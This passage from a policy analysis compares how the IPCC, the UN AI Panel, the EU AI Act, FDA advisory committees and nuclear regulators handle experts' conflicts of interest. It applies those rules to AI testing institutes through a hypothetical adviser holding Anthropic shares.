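The Bureau disagreed about when authors should declare their interests. At present they declare them before appointment, often after the working group has picked them. Seneviratne and Robert Vautard wanted forms at the nomination stage because finding a conflict after choosing a team is very disruptive, as replacing one author can upset the balance of regions and specialisms. Other members replied that thousands of nominees would have to fill in forms for nothing. They also feared that selectors would reject people early because of the sector they worked in, and that the extra paperwork would burden experts from developing countries most. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, added that a form at the nomination stage implies that exclusion is the only remedy, while a later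 one leaves time to find another solution.

As a compromise, several members suggested explaining the conflict rules in the call for nominations and collecting the full form later. That seems reasonable for the IPCC, because nominees could anticipate a conflict without the IPCC having to ask thousands of unsuccessful candidates about their finances.

Many governments also named conflict-of-interest procedures as a priority at the March session, according to *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton and Wilkins, 2026). The IPCC's legal officer advised that the panel could address these effectively by amending its rules. But governments couldn't agree on how to run the wider review of IPCC procedures, and they postponed the review to future sessions without setting a date.

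### Patents among the authors

Outsiders can't read the forms, but they can find some interests in patents, which are public and name the inventor. In *Patent-holders on expert committees*, Thorstensen (2015) used patents to estimate how many IPCC contributors had a possible stake in the technologies they assessed.

Thorstensen's study began with a complaint from the campaign organisation ETC Group before a 2011 IPCC meeting on geoengineering. ETC objected that the meeting's steering group included scientists with pending patents on geoengineering technologies, and said that asking them whether the field needed more research was like asking hungry bears whether they would like honey. Thorstensen inferred that patent-holders should be more common in reports about a single technology than in broad ones, and set out to test this.

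Thorstensen collected the names of contributors to two full reports, the 2011 geoengineering meeting, and the chapters relevant to geoengineering in a third report, then searched for each name in the World Intellectual Property Organization's patent database and in Google's. Thorstensen counted only climate-related patents and applications from before the report's publication. These included patents on extracting oil, coal and gas as well as on removing carbon dioxide.

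| IPCC document | Contributors | With patents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture and storage report, 2005 | 140 | 27 | 19.3% |
| Geoengineering meeting, 2011 | 67 | 2 | 3.0% |
| Physical science report, geoengineering chapters, 2013 | 151 | 6 | 4.0% |
| Mitigation report, 2014 | 271 | 16 | 5.9% |

Almost a fifth of the contributors to the carbon capture report had relevant patents, which fits ETC's worry. In the chapter on mineral carbonation, which turns carbon dioxide into solid rock, nearly three-quarters did. But there were only two patent-holders at the geoengineering meeting that ETC had complained about. In the broad mitigation report, patents were most common in the chapters on buildings and transport, and one contributor had 89. Overall, patents seemed to be linked more to practical engineering than to a focus on a single technology.

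Thorstensen cautioned that the study found patents but did not show that their holders had conflicts of interest. A patent may be worthless, or its income may go to the inventor's university. Searching by name can also confuse two people or miss someone. Most importantly, the study didn't test whether chapters with many patent-holders were more favorable to the patented technologies, so it can't show that anyone's interest affected the text.

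The 2005 report came out six years before the IPCC had a conflict-of-interest policy, so its authors broke no IPCC conflict rule by leaving their patents undeclared. The 2014 authors worked under the new policy, which includes intellectual property among the interests to disclose. Some may well have declared their patents and discussed them with the working group, but outsiders can't find out because the forms are confidential.

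The study found that about 25% of the academics who contributed to the carbon capture report held patents, almost the same share as among contributors from business (26.9%). Thorstensen thought the case for treating patents as a conflict was strongest for academics, because readers are less likely to expect a commercial interest from a professor than from someone at an energy company. But inventors are often among the leading experts in their field, and a ban on patent-holders would have removed most of the mineral carbonation chapter's authors.

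An outsider would have trouble repeating the study for AI, because no comparable database lists the researchers who hold shares or options in Anthropic or OpenAI. The members' own declarations are usually the only source on lab equity, so it is more important for an AI panel to collect them properly and to let somebody outside the panel check them.

### The UN AI Panel

The UN AI Panel has adopted the first step of the IPCC's system. The founding resolution leaves most of the later ones open.

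| Step | IPCC | UN AI Panel's founding resolution |
|---|---|---|
| When people declare | Officers at nomination, authors before appointment, then yearly updates | At nomination, then on an ongoing basis |
| What they declare | Significant and relevant current interests | All conflicts of interest, which could be financial, professional or personal |
| How they declare | On a standard form that anyone can read blank | Not specified |
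| Who reviews it | A committee or the working group's leaders | Not specified |
| What can follow | Sale, recusal, exclusion or a public exception | Not specified |
| What becomes public | Committee reports, and any exception for a conflicted author | Not specified for members' interests |

The UN AI Panel collects declarations of interest earlier than the IPCC does. The UN General Assembly required all candidates to include their conflicts of interest in their nominations, which is what Seneviratne and Vautard want for IPCC authors. Thousands of people applied, so collecting declarations on that scale is evidently possible, though it isn't publicly known how closely anyone read them.

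The wording is also strong. The resolution "requires" candidates to make a full disclosure, while it only "encourages" governments, companies and foundations to support the panel. But requiring people to disclose "all conflicts of interest" leaves them to decide what counts as a conflict. Adviser A might honestly believe that owning a minority of shares in a former employer creates no conflict for someone who wants strict regulation. If the form asked about shareholdings, as the IPCC's does, A would have to report the shares anyway.

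The resolution doesn't separate conflict from bias either. It asks for balance in geography and gender and for an interdisciplinary perspective, but not for a balance of opinions about AI. This matters for one of Tucker and colleagues' complaints about the panel's preliminary report in July 2026. They wrote that it concentrated on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and that this emphasis matched the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members, though they didn't doubt these members' integrity.

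By the IPCC's definitions, this complaint is mostly about bias. Researchers naturally think their own subject is important, and a declaration of shareholdings wouldn't reveal that. The remedy would be to choose members with different views and explain how the panel ranked its topics, which is roughly what the critics asked for. The complaint would be about conflict of interest only if a member stood to gain materially from the emphasis, for example through a company that sells safety testing.

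The strength of the critics' complaint about missing declarations depends on which body the preliminary report is compared with. The critics set out three levels of openness. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database, the WHO discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a standing committee review confidential forms. They recommended the first for the AI panel. The preliminary report fell short of the European Medicines Agency's practice but not of the IPCC's, because the IPCC doesn't publish individual declarations either.

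The UN AI Panel's process for handling conflicts of interest is also less clear than the IPCC's. The IPCC publishes its blank disclosure form, who will review it, and what the reviewers may do about a conflict. The United Nations says that panel members must disclose interests and serve in a personal capacity, and that these requirements help to keep the panel's advice impartial, but it doesn't explain in the same account who receives the disclosures or what happens next. The critics asked for a standing conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules as well as published declarations. The committee is arguably more urgent, because publishing a member's interests doesn't keep that member out of a discussion.

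Published declarations would still be useful, as the cases of the panel's co-chairs show. Yoshua Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, and chairs the International AI Safety Report, a separate review of the evidence for governments. Maria Ressa co-founded the news company Rappler. An AI version of the IPCC's form would cover roles like these, and a "yes" would not mean that either co-chair had a conflict. The UN's short biographies mention LawZero and Rappler, so readers already know about the most visible ties. They don't know about any investments, consulting fees or grants, and they know even less about the other 38 members.

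The critics followed their own advice, at least in part. In a few sentences below the article, Virginia Dignum disclosed that she had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the critics named the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation as funders of their research group.

### Who pays for the panel

The panel's funding matters as well as its members' interests. The founding resolution invites governments, companies, foundations and others to make voluntary contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency". The preliminary report named its four donors but gave no amounts. It is debatable whether names alone satisfy the resolution, because disclosing a contribution usually means giving the amount as well as the donor. The report also didn't separate money from support in kind, such as staff or travel.

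The resolution suggests using such contributions for travel, among other things, particularly for participants from developing countries. The IPCC's form includes a question about who pays for authors' trips. A similar question would let the UN AI Panel match donors to individual members, which a list of donors at the front of a report doesn't allow.

Tucker and colleagues wanted pooled contributions, so that no single government's money would be tied to a particular piece of work. They also objected that the panel's secretariat sits inside the UN's digital technology office, which has its own policy aims. The UN says that the secretariat supports the panel without directing the science, and that the panel's findings don't need UN approval. Not needing approval gives the panel more freedom than the IPCC, where governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. If anything, that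 freedom makes the authors' declarations of interest more important, because fewer people can block a sentence biased by private interests.

### Public declarations by law

The European Union's AI Act requires each expert on its scientific panel to draw up a public declaration of interests, whereas the IPCC keeps declarations confidential. Article 68 provides for the panel, which supports enforcement of the law, especially for general-purpose models. Its members must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models, must also set up procedures to prevent and manage conflicts of interest.

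Adviser A could hardly meet the independence requirement while owning $166,000 of Anthropic shares. Selling them would help, but Article 68 doesn't specify how long someone must have been away from a former employer. The IPCC might accept A after a sale or a promise to stay out of certain discussions. The EU's approach is stricter because its experts can alert the AI Office to a risk from a particular company's model, whereas IPCC authors summarise a whole field of research in large teams.

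The UN AI Panel is closer to the IPCC in this respect, so it has less need for a strict entry requirement. It could still publish declarations. The main argument against this is that good people might refuse to serve, but that is less of a concern for the UN AI Panel, which needs 40 members and had about 65 applicants for every seat, than for the IPCC, which needs hundreds of volunteers. The panel could protect members' privacy by publishing the name of each company and the type of interest without the exact value. Reviewing the forms shouldn't take long, since the IPCC's committee reviewed 46 officers' updates at a single meeting in February 2026.

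## Screening members before each meeting at the FDA

The FDA asks its committee members before every meeting about their interests, mainly those connected with that day's topic, whereas the IPCC asks its officers to update their declarations once a year. A cardiologist with shares in one drug company may have a conflict of interest in March, when the committee reviews that company's drug, but not in June, when it reviews an unrelated one.

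### From the agenda to the meeting

FDA staff first decide the meeting's topic and the expertise it needs. The topic largely determines which companies are relevant. Under FDA's 2016 draft guidance, *Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues and Granting Authorizations for Participation*, the company that submitted the product is generally a party to the matter, as are some others with a financial stake in it, such as licensees.

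A member's shares in a competitor can create a conflict of interest even though the competitor isn't a party. The Code of Federal Regulations (2009) gives the example of a committee that reviews a new lung cancer drug while one member owns stock in the maker of the only similar drug on the market. If the FDA approved the new drug, the older one would lose sales.

Each member then fills in a confidential form that the FDA designed for its committees. It asks about current interests related to the topic, such as shares, grants and consulting contracts, and covers the member's spouse, dependent children and business partners. It also asks about the past year's work as an expert witness, speaker or writer, and about anything else that might make the member look partial.

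The FDA relies on these answers. Officials told the GAO that they don't review other sources because they consider them unreliable or not directly relevant. Staff may ask about an unreported interest if they happen to know of it, but a member who forgot or hid a shareholding could easily pass the screening.

The agency's ethics office reviews the forms. If it finds a problem, it works with the staff organising the meeting to decide whether to exclude the member or seek permission for them to attend. The permission is a waiver if the member has a financial conflict under Section 208, or an appearance authorization if the only concern is whether the member would appear impartial. Members can also choose to step aside.

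The FDA has to post any waiver on its website at least 15 days before the meeting, with its reasons for granting it and the type and size of the interest. If the agency learns of the interest less than 30 days before the meeting, the U.S. Code allows it to post the waiver later, but no later than the day of the meeting.

When the meeting opens, an official reads out a conflict-of-interest statement that names anyone with a waiver. The official also reminds members that the discussion may turn to companies that aren't on the agenda. Members with an interest in one of those companies have to leave that part of the discussion, and the record will show that they did.

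### The tests for letting someone take part

| Permission | Who can receive it | What the agency has to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver, size test (Section 208(b)(1)) | Any federal employee, including special government employees | The interest isn't substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of the person's work |
| Waiver, need test (Section 208(b)(3)) | Special government employees on committees under the Federal Advisory Committee Act | The need for the person outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest |
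| Appearance authorization | Any federal employee whose impartiality is in question but who has no disqualifying financial conflict | The government's interest in the person's participation outweighs the concern that a reasonable person may question the agency's integrity |

Both waiver tests come from the U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009). For the size test, officials can consider the kind of interest, the amount of money at stake, the size of the holding relative to the person's other assets, and how much discretion the person will have. Under the regulations, statements about someone's good character are irrelevant. This is sensible because letting officials vouch for people they liked would make the test about reputation instead of money.

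For the need test, officials can also consider how unusual the person's qualifications are and how hard it would be to find someone equally qualified without a conflict. This is less demanding than the IPCC's exception for a "unique contribution", because the agency only has to weigh the difficulty of finding a substitute, not show that none exists. Someone with a large holding could qualify if the agency needed them badly enough. Under either test, the official who appointed the person, or a delegate, must issue the waiver in writing before the person does any work on the matter.

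The appearance test covers relationships that Section 208 leaves out, such as those with a parent or adult child who is close to the member, or with any organisation the member worked or consulted for in the 12 months before the meeting. The FDA asks whether a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question the member's impartiality. The Office of Government Ethics has explained that this standard excludes the views of "the unreasonable, uninformed, or overly zealous". That partly answers the Institute of Medicine committee's worry that rules about appearances give too much weight to uninformed suspicion.

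If a reasonable person would have doubts, the FDA considers six factors before it decides whether to authorize the member anyway:

- the nature of the relationship
- the effect of the outcome on the finances of the other person in the relationship
- the importance of the member's role
- how sensitive the matter is
- how hard it would be to find another expert
- whether a smaller role would solve the problem, such as joining the discussion without voting

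One of the FDA's worked examples is the dean of a medical school whose university has a grant for unrelated research from the company under review. The case for letting the dean take part would be stronger if none of the grant went to the dean personally, the university didn't depend on it, the company sold many other products, and the other available experts had closer ties to the company.

Suppose Adviser A sold the Anthropic shares and then joined a federal committee reviewing an Anthropic model. The shares would no longer be a problem under Section 208. But A left the company only eight months ago, so A would probably need an appearance authorization for the next four months, until the one-year period ends. A could still need permission after that if A had helped train the model, because the FDA's approach doesn't apply the one-year limit to past work on the product itself.

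The appearance test also has a catch-all clause for other circumstances that raise doubts about impartiality, and critics think the FDA has taken the idea too far. Public Citizen and seven others complained in *Comments on the FDA's Draft Guidance on Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues* that the agency was inappropriately excluding members for "intellectual bias", a phrase that doesn't appear in the draft guidance. If they are right, the FDA has been excluding people for strong opinions instead of balancing those opinions against others. An AI institute that copied the clause would have to apply it carefully, because many of the best-qualified people have said publicly how dangerous they think frontier models are.

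### A surgeon with shares in two competitors

In January 2025 the FDA committee that reviews painkillers and anaesthetics met to discuss the Japanese company Seikagaku's application for condoliase, an injection for leg pain caused by a slipped disc. The FDA invited John Kirkpatrick, a spine surgeon at a Veterans Affairs hospital in Florida, as a temporary voting member. He owned stock in two competing firms, worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in total. The holding was less than 5% of his investments outside real estate, according to the GAO, but probably too large for the standing exemption for small shareholdings.

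Kirkpatrick's hospital job already made him a regular federal employee, so the need test wasn't available and the waiver had to pass the size test. In a memo to the surgeon, *Waiver to Allow Participation in a Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee*, the FDA's commissioner concluded that the waiver passed (Califf, 2024).

Much of the memo is nevertheless about why the FDA needed him. Few people with the right expertise were available, and Kirkpatrick would be one of only two surgeons on the panel. The agency wanted both an orthopaedic surgeon and a neurosurgeon for balance. The regulations let officials consider need as an additional factor in the size test, so discussing it didn't break any rule. But the memo shows that the two tests overlap more in practice than the statute suggests.

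The decision to grant the waiver seems reasonable. The most important factor is how much the shares could gain or lose because of the committee's advice, which is usually far less than their full value. If the advice had moved both share prices by 2%, for example, Kirkpatrick would have gained or lost between $500 and $1,000. Shares in competitors would also have given him a reason to oppose the drug. FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Anesthetic and Analgesic Drug Products Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) record that the committee voted 8 to 4 that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks, so no single vote could have changed the majority. The agency later rejected the drug despite the vote.

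Comparing Kirkpatrick's shares with his other investments is less convincing as a general test. The shares were worth at least $25,000 and made up less than 5% of the total, so he must have had more than $500,000 invested outside real estate. A less wealthy surgeon with the same shares would have looked more conflicted. This is partly reasonable, since a given loss matters less to a richer person, but it also makes waivers easier for wealthier people to get. Adviser A's $166,000 would be below 5% only if A had more than $3.3 million in investments.

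The FDA followed its disclosure rules. It posted the waiver 18 days before the meeting. The FDA's transcript, *Meeting of the Anesthetic and Analgesic Drug Products Advisory Committee* (2025), shows that an official then read out Kirkpatrick's name, the value range and the fact that the firms were competitors. Anyone who disagreed with the waiver had the information to object before Kirkpatrick voted.

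The same official announced that the non-voting industry representative worked for Sparian Biosciences, a biotech company. The representative, its chief executive and co-founder, needed no waiver.

### How often the FDA steps in

The Kirkpatrick waiver was the only one at 17 opioid-related meetings between June 2018 and May 2025. The GAO counted 496 invitations to these meetings. The table compares these meetings with those of other committees at the FDA's drug centre between June 2018 and September 2024. The percentages are shares of invitations, so someone invited to five meetings counts five times.

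| Meetings | Invitations | Recusals | Waivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid-related | 496 | 15 (3.0%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Cancer drugs | 673 | 57 (8.5%) | 24 (3.6%) |
| All others at the drug centre | 1,893 | 66 (3.5%) | 27 (1.4%) |

Recusals were rare at the opioid meetings, averaging fewer than one per meeting. The share of pain specialists with conflicts of interest could still be higher than 3%, because the FDA may avoid inviting people whose ties it already knows about, and members may leave ties off their forms.

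The cancer committee received nearly half of the waivers outside the opioid meetings, although it had only about a quarter of the invitations. It had more conflicts, presumably because so many oncologists work with drug companies, but the FDA does not appear to have treated them more leniently. The FDA waived 30% of the cancer committee's 81 financial conflicts, counting recusals and waivers together, and 29% of those on the other committees. At the opioid meetings it waived only one conflict out of 16, though that number is too small to show that it was deliberately stricter.

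Experts on frontier AI are probably more like oncologists than like most other medical specialists in this respect. An AI body that screened its advisers properly should therefore expect a fair number of recusals and waivers. If it reported none, outsiders would have reason to question how thorough its screening was.

The FDA also granted seven appearance authorizations for the opioid meetings, or 1.4% of invitations. Across the whole agency, it granted 123 between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, about 18 a year. Members of the drug centre's committees received 87 of them. The GAO didn't report how many invitations the agency sent in those years, so the agency-wide rate is unknown. Researchers cited by the GAO counted 201 authorizations at 385 meetings from 2008 to 2014, or roughly one for every two meetings. The opioid committees had slightly fewer, about two for every five meetings.

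The public can read waivers but not appearance authorizations. FDA officials said that federal ethics regulations generally prohibit the agency from disclosing the authorizations because they contain information from confidential forms. The public could therefore learn about the one waiver granted for the opioid meetings but not about the seven authorizations. Those seven presumably concerned weaker ties, although a recent job at the company under review needs only an authorization, and many people would consider that more serious than a small shareholding.

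Guest speakers face looser rules than members. They have to fill in a similar form, and the FDA can withdraw an invitation. It can also let a speaker with a conflict take part without a waiver if the speaker acknowledges the interest at the meeting. Of 22 guest speakers at the opioid meetings, 15 made a statement about their financial interests. Similar rules could work well for engineers from AI companies, who may need to explain how a model works but don't need a say in whether it is safe.

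### From a cap on waivers to missing guidance

Congress used to limit how many waivers the FDA could grant. A 2007 law used as its baseline the share of places at committee meetings that went to people with waivers in fiscal 2007. It capped the share at 95% of that baseline in 2008 and lowered the cap by five percentage points a year, to 75% in 2012. If the baseline had been 10% of places, for example, the limit would have been 9.5% in 2008 and 7.5% in 2012. The law also required the FDA to review candidates' finances before appointing them, to reduce the need for waivers later.

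In 2008 the agency replaced its criteria from 2000, which staff had struggled with and which were complicated and left a lot to discretion. The new guidance had ten steps and a simple limit. A member generally couldn't take part if her disqualifying interests, combined with those of her spouse and minor children, exceeded $50,000, "regardless of the need for her expertise" (FDA, 2008). Her employer's interests didn't count towards the limit.

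Under that guidance Kirkpatrick could still have received a waiver, but Adviser A, with more than three times the limit, generally could not have. A fixed limit is crude, but it lets people estimate whether they would be eligible before they apply. Unlike the percentage comparison, it also doesn't favour wealthy members.

Congress abolished the cap in 2012. The main argument against the cap was that it made seats hard to fill. In a headline listed beside its article *FDA Expands Advisory Cmte. Disclosures As Congress Directs Conflict Reductions*, the trade publication Pink Sheet reported that vacancies remained high even as the FDA stepped up its search for members. The 2012 law also required the FDA to ask outside groups to suggest members at least every 180 days, and to report each year how many people it had contacted who then didn't take part because of a financial conflict.

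Committees can also have empty seats because appointments are slow or busy specialists decline them, so vacancies alone don't show that the cap was to blame. Waivers also remained uncommon after Congress lifted the cap, so it can't have been the only thing keeping their number down. According to FDA reports, people with waivers made up between zero and almost 4% of meeting participants each year from 2015 to 2024.

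Some critics want to go further than the cap did. Public Citizen (2024) recommended that the FDA reduce the number of voting members with waivers to zero, "with rare exceptions". This would have affected at most 52 of the 3,062 invitations (1.7%) across all the drug-centre meetings in the table. Such a small loss might be worth accepting for more public trust, but almost half of it would have been on the cancer committee, and some of those specialists may have been very difficult to replace.

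In 2019 the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance because it planned to update it for the 2012 law and other policy changes. It hadn't published a replacement when the GAO reported in March 2026, though officials had said in July 2025 that a draft was under review. The GAO found that the public therefore couldn't tell how the agency decides whether a member has a financial conflict, or whether its decisions are consistent. It also found no public explanation of how the agency screens guest speakers. The GAO recommended that the FDA set a timetable for the new guidance and, in the meantime, publish the criteria it uses.

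The health department agreed with the recommendations, but the GAO's website still listed all of them as open in May 2026. In July, the FDA's list of guidance, *Advisory Committee Guidance Documents*, still had nothing on how the agency identifies financial conflicts.

The 2012 law required guidance only on interests that members disclose and the FDA then finds not to be disqualifying. The agency could meet that requirement without explaining how it decides on waivers, so the recommendation to publish its working criteria is more useful. The guidance on appearances is available, but the FDA has labelled it a draft since 2016.

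The commissioner's April 2025 plan to remove industry representatives didn't fill this gap, because it concerned only members who can't vote. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reported that the FDA held fewer committee meetings than usual that year and went against the committees' advice in three of seven cases, including condoliase.

### Screening for tests instead of meetings

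The FDA's system depends on each meeting having a date and an agenda. Its drug centre held fewer than 20 committee meetings a year in the period the GAO studied, so staff had time to check every member's form before each one. UK AISI and CAISI were set up to test models as companies develop them, so they have no fixed calendar.

An institute that tests AI models could naturally screen its testers before each assignment, as the FDA screens members before each meeting. Each time the institute agreed to test a model, an ethics official would list the affected companies and check the proposed testers against the list before they got access. Testers would need to keep their declarations up to date by reporting a new shareholding or job negotiation when it happened, rather than once a year. The official should also be independent of the testing team, because the team will usually want its most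 experienced people on the job regardless of what they own.

Rival companies would be the hardest part. The FDA can usually identify the few drugs that compete with the one under review, but frontier models compete with one another for almost all uses. A bad safety result for an OpenAI model could plausibly raise the value of Anthropic's shares. If an institute counted every rival as affected, Adviser A could not work on any frontier model without a waiver. Screening each test separately would then achieve little more than a flat ban on such shares, which would be simpler. If the institute counted only the developer of the model being tested, A could test the products of Anthropic's main competitors while holding $166,000 in Anthropic.

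US rules offer some tools for handling conflicts in continuous work. Employees who are likely to receive assignments that conflict with their interests should warn their supervisor, who can give the work to someone else. But the 2009 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations doesn't require most employees to put a recusal in writing. An AI institute should require a written record so that people can check later who stayed out of which test.

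A single waiver can also cover all of someone's duties, including future interests if it describes them specifically enough. This would save a lot of paperwork, but the official would make one decision for dozens of models. Kirkpatrick's waiver, by contrast, covered one meeting on one day. A reasonable compromise would be to let a waiver run for a few months and require a new decision whenever the tester was assigned to a different company's model. For CAISI's full-time staff, the waiver would have to pass the size test, since the need test applies only to special government employees on advisory committees.

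The institute couldn't copy the FDA's 15-day rule exactly, because a notice about a tester's shares could reveal that a company had an unreleased model ready for testing. It could publish the waiver with the test results instead. If the results stayed secret, it could publish yearly totals of recusals, waivers and authorizations, as the FDA does for recusals and waivers.

It is unclear whether either institute has published a procedure like this. UK AISI's introductory page doesn't mention one, but that isn't enough for a verdict of "norm missing". CAISI's staff are presumably subject to the public federal tests described above, but those tests don't show how the centre checks a tester's interests against a particular model. Anyone can ask the Commerce Department for copies of waivers it has granted to CAISI staff, which would at least show whether the department has used the formal process.

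## Fixed bans on shares and industry ties at nuclear regulators

Nuclear regulators avoid much of this screening by banning certain ties in advance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bans certain shareholdings. After the Fukushima accident, Japan's government went further and barred people who had recently worked in the industry from leading its new regulator. A share ban costs an expert some money, but a ban based on recent industry work can keep the expert out for years.

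### The NRC's list of forbidden shares

The ban dates from the NRC's *Supplemental Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1994). Covered employees, their spouses and their minor children may not own securities of any organisation on a list that the agency publishes at least once a year. Securities include shares, bonds, options and interests in a trust. The list covers companies that run reactors or have applied to run them, reactor manufacturers, engineering firms that serve nuclear plants, major fuel companies, and all their parent companies.

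The NRC's January 2025 list of prohibited securities includes utilities such as Duke Energy, conglomerates such as Honeywell, and newer companies such as TerraPower and Oklo (NRC, 2025). Staff may not own these securities "in any amount", so an engineer with $200 of Honeywell shares has to sell them even though Honeywell earns most of its money outside the nuclear industry. The ban also covers energy and utility funds that hold more than 25% of their assets in companies on the list, but not general index funds.

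The NRC's August 2026 list of positions that meet the criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations includes commissioners, senior executives and most of the experienced technical staff. It leaves out most computing and personnel staff. Special government employees are also exempt, except for the judges on the licensing board and the members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's main panel of outside experts.

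Section 208 still applies to everyone, and it also covers shares that aren't on the list. An employee who owns stock in an unlisted supplier may keep it but has to stay out of particular matters that would affect its value.

### Ninety days to sell

New employees in covered positions sign a form listing any forbidden securities they own, and then have 90 days to sell them. The same deadline applies when the NRC adds a company to the list or when an employee inherits shares. Until the sale, the employee must stay out of matters that would affect the shares' value. The NRC's chairman can extend the deadline in cases of undue hardship.

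Selling can lead to a large tax bill. Full-time employees can defer capital gains tax if they get a certificate from the Office of Government Ethics before they sell and reinvest the proceeds in US government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. By law, special government employees can't get this certificate. Under the NRC's *Prohibited Securities* (2022), an internal directive, they can instead ask the chairman to waive the ban if selling would cause substantial financial hardship. The chairman may refuse if the member would then have to recuse themselves from a significant share of the committee's work.

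The chairman can also waive the ban for any employee if it isn't needed for public confidence in a particular case, or if the employee legally can't sell. For example, a former employer's share plan may prevent a sale until a certain date. The employee then has to sell within 90 days of being allowed to. The waiver only lets the employee keep the shares. To work on matters that affect the company, they would normally need a separate waiver under Section 208.

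If CAISI had a similar ban, with every developer of frontier models on its list, Adviser A would have 90 days to sell the 2,000 Anthropic shares. Nobody would need to work out whether $166,000 was a large sum for A. If a lock-up agreement still prevented A from selling after the November public offering, A could ask for a waiver until the lock-up ended. The ban would also deal with the problem of rivals, because testers wouldn't own shares in any developer on the list.

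### The reactor safeguards committee

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviews safety studies and applications for reactor permits and licences. It has at most 15 members, according to the eCFR's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. In its 2026 call for new members, the NRC asked applicants to set aside about 100 days a year if appointed, according to a summary in PolicyRisk's *Join NRC's Unpaid Nuclear Safety Brain Trust* (2026). That is far more time than an FDA committee member gives, but it leaves time for other work.

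The share ban does little to restrict committee members' outside work. Full-time NRC staff need written approval before they take paid work with a nuclear company, but special government employees don't. A committee member who is a special government employee could therefore consult for a reactor manufacturer despite being barred from owning its shares, so the committee also needs screening and recusal.

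Under the NRC's *Conflict of interest reviews of advisory committee members' outside interests* (2002), the agency's lawyers and an NRC official assigned to the committee review each member's outside interests on appointment and once a year after that. Most special government employees at the agency file confidential financial reports, but those who work more than 60 days a year and are paid at a high enough rate must file public ones. Outsiders may therefore be able to read some committee members' reports, which they can't do for FDA committee members.

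Between reviews, members must identify their own conflicts and tell the staff before the meeting. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Bylaws* (2026) also bar them from reviewing work they did outside the committee. An engineer who had analysed a reactor's cooling system for a national laboratory could not help the committee judge that analysis, even if the engineer no longer earned anything from it.

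A member with a conflict may stay in the room, while an FDA member with one must leave. The member may ask factual questions, correct other members' mistakes and offer technical insights, but should not praise or criticise the work, suggest changes to the committee's report or vote on it. This keeps useful knowledge available, but technical insight is hard to separate from opinion. For example, a member who explains why a valve test was thorough is offering both.

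The committee can accept this risk because it normally meets and drafts its reports in public, so outsiders can hear if a member goes too far. Each final report should also name anyone who was recused. An AI institute that tests models in secret would lack this public scrutiny, so it would have more reason to ask the conflicted person to leave after answering the factual questions.

The committee's chairman can waive these restrictions for a member after consulting the agency's lawyers, and the NRC's chairman can waive them for the committee's chairman. Both waivers must be in writing, but the bylaws don't require anyone to publish them.

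### Contractors that also work for the industry

The securities ban applies only to NRC employees, as the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Prohibited Security Ownership Process* points out. The agency also hires companies and laboratories, some of which may work for the utilities and manufacturers it regulates.

For contractors, the NRC judges each case separately. Its contracting rules require every prospective contractor to describe any relationships that could create a conflict of interest, including those with regulated companies. The agency then tries to avoid, eliminate or neutralise any conflict, and officials cannot make these decisions "automatically or routinely". One reason to prefer judgement is that a large engineering firm may have a conflict over one reactor and none over another, so a complete ban would exclude it from work it could do fairly.

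The U.S. Code lets the NRC hire a contractor despite a conflict if this is in the country's best interests and the contract includes conditions to reduce the conflict. The NRC may hire the Department of Energy or the operators of the department's facilities even when it can't reduce the conflict, provided it has an adequate justification.

This exception probably reflects how much nuclear expertise the department's laboratories have. The NRC's staff had already examined the problem in *Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories* (Travers, 1999). If the NRC gained broad power to regulate the department, conflict rules might stop it from hiring the department's laboratories, so the commissioners needed to know who else could do the work.

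AI institutes face a similar problem if they buy tests from outside companies. A testing company might earn most of its revenue from AI developers and worry about losing those clients if it gave the government harsh results. Its employees might also own equity in AI labs and not be covered by the institute's staff rules. An institute could copy the NRC and require bidders to name their clients and describe their staff's holdings. It could then let a company build general tests for dangerous capabilities but bar it from testing a client's model.

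CAISI's contracts presumably fall under the general US procurement rules on organisational conflicts, which the NRC partly replaces with its own. UK AISI's introductory page doesn't cover contractors' conflicts, but a procurement rule would more likely appear in tender documents. These points don't establish whether either institute has published its own rule for contractors.

### Japan's limits after Fukushima

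Japan's parliament appointed a ten-member commission to investigate the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. After 900 hours of hearings, the commission found that the relationship between the old regulator and Tepco, the plant's operator, amounted to "regulatory capture", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. In a passage quoted in beSpacific's *Report*, the commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco. It attributed the accident to how the organisations and the regulatory system worked rather than to the competence of particular people. If that is right, appointing better people would not have been enough without new rules about their ties.

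A new Nuclear Regulation Authority, with a chairman and four commissioners, took over in September 2012. The law already kept current employees and directors of nuclear operators off the commission but didn't cover former ones. In July 2012 the government added two limits, reported in Eco-Business' *Rules for selecting members of new nuclear regulatory organization decided*:

- Nobody could serve who had worked for a nuclear operator or industry group in the previous three years.
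- Nobody could serve who had personally received more than 500,000 yen in a year from any one operator during those three years.

The sum was worth about $4,900 in 2014. The official wording of the second limit differs slightly from the version Eco-Business reported. In a 2012 note to parliament, Japan's Cabinet Secretariat set the limit at 500,000 yen or more from one operator within three years, and didn't mention a yearly total. Someone who earned 200,000 yen a year from one operator for three years would fail the official version but pass the reported one.

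The government treated research money more leniently. Candidates had to disclose the donors and amounts of industry donations to their research and laboratories over three years, but donations didn't disqualify them. They also had to report how many of their laboratory's graduates had gone to work for each nuclear operator. This information is useful because a professor whose students need jobs in an industry has a reason to stay on good terms with it. It would be just as informative for machine learning professors on an AI panel.

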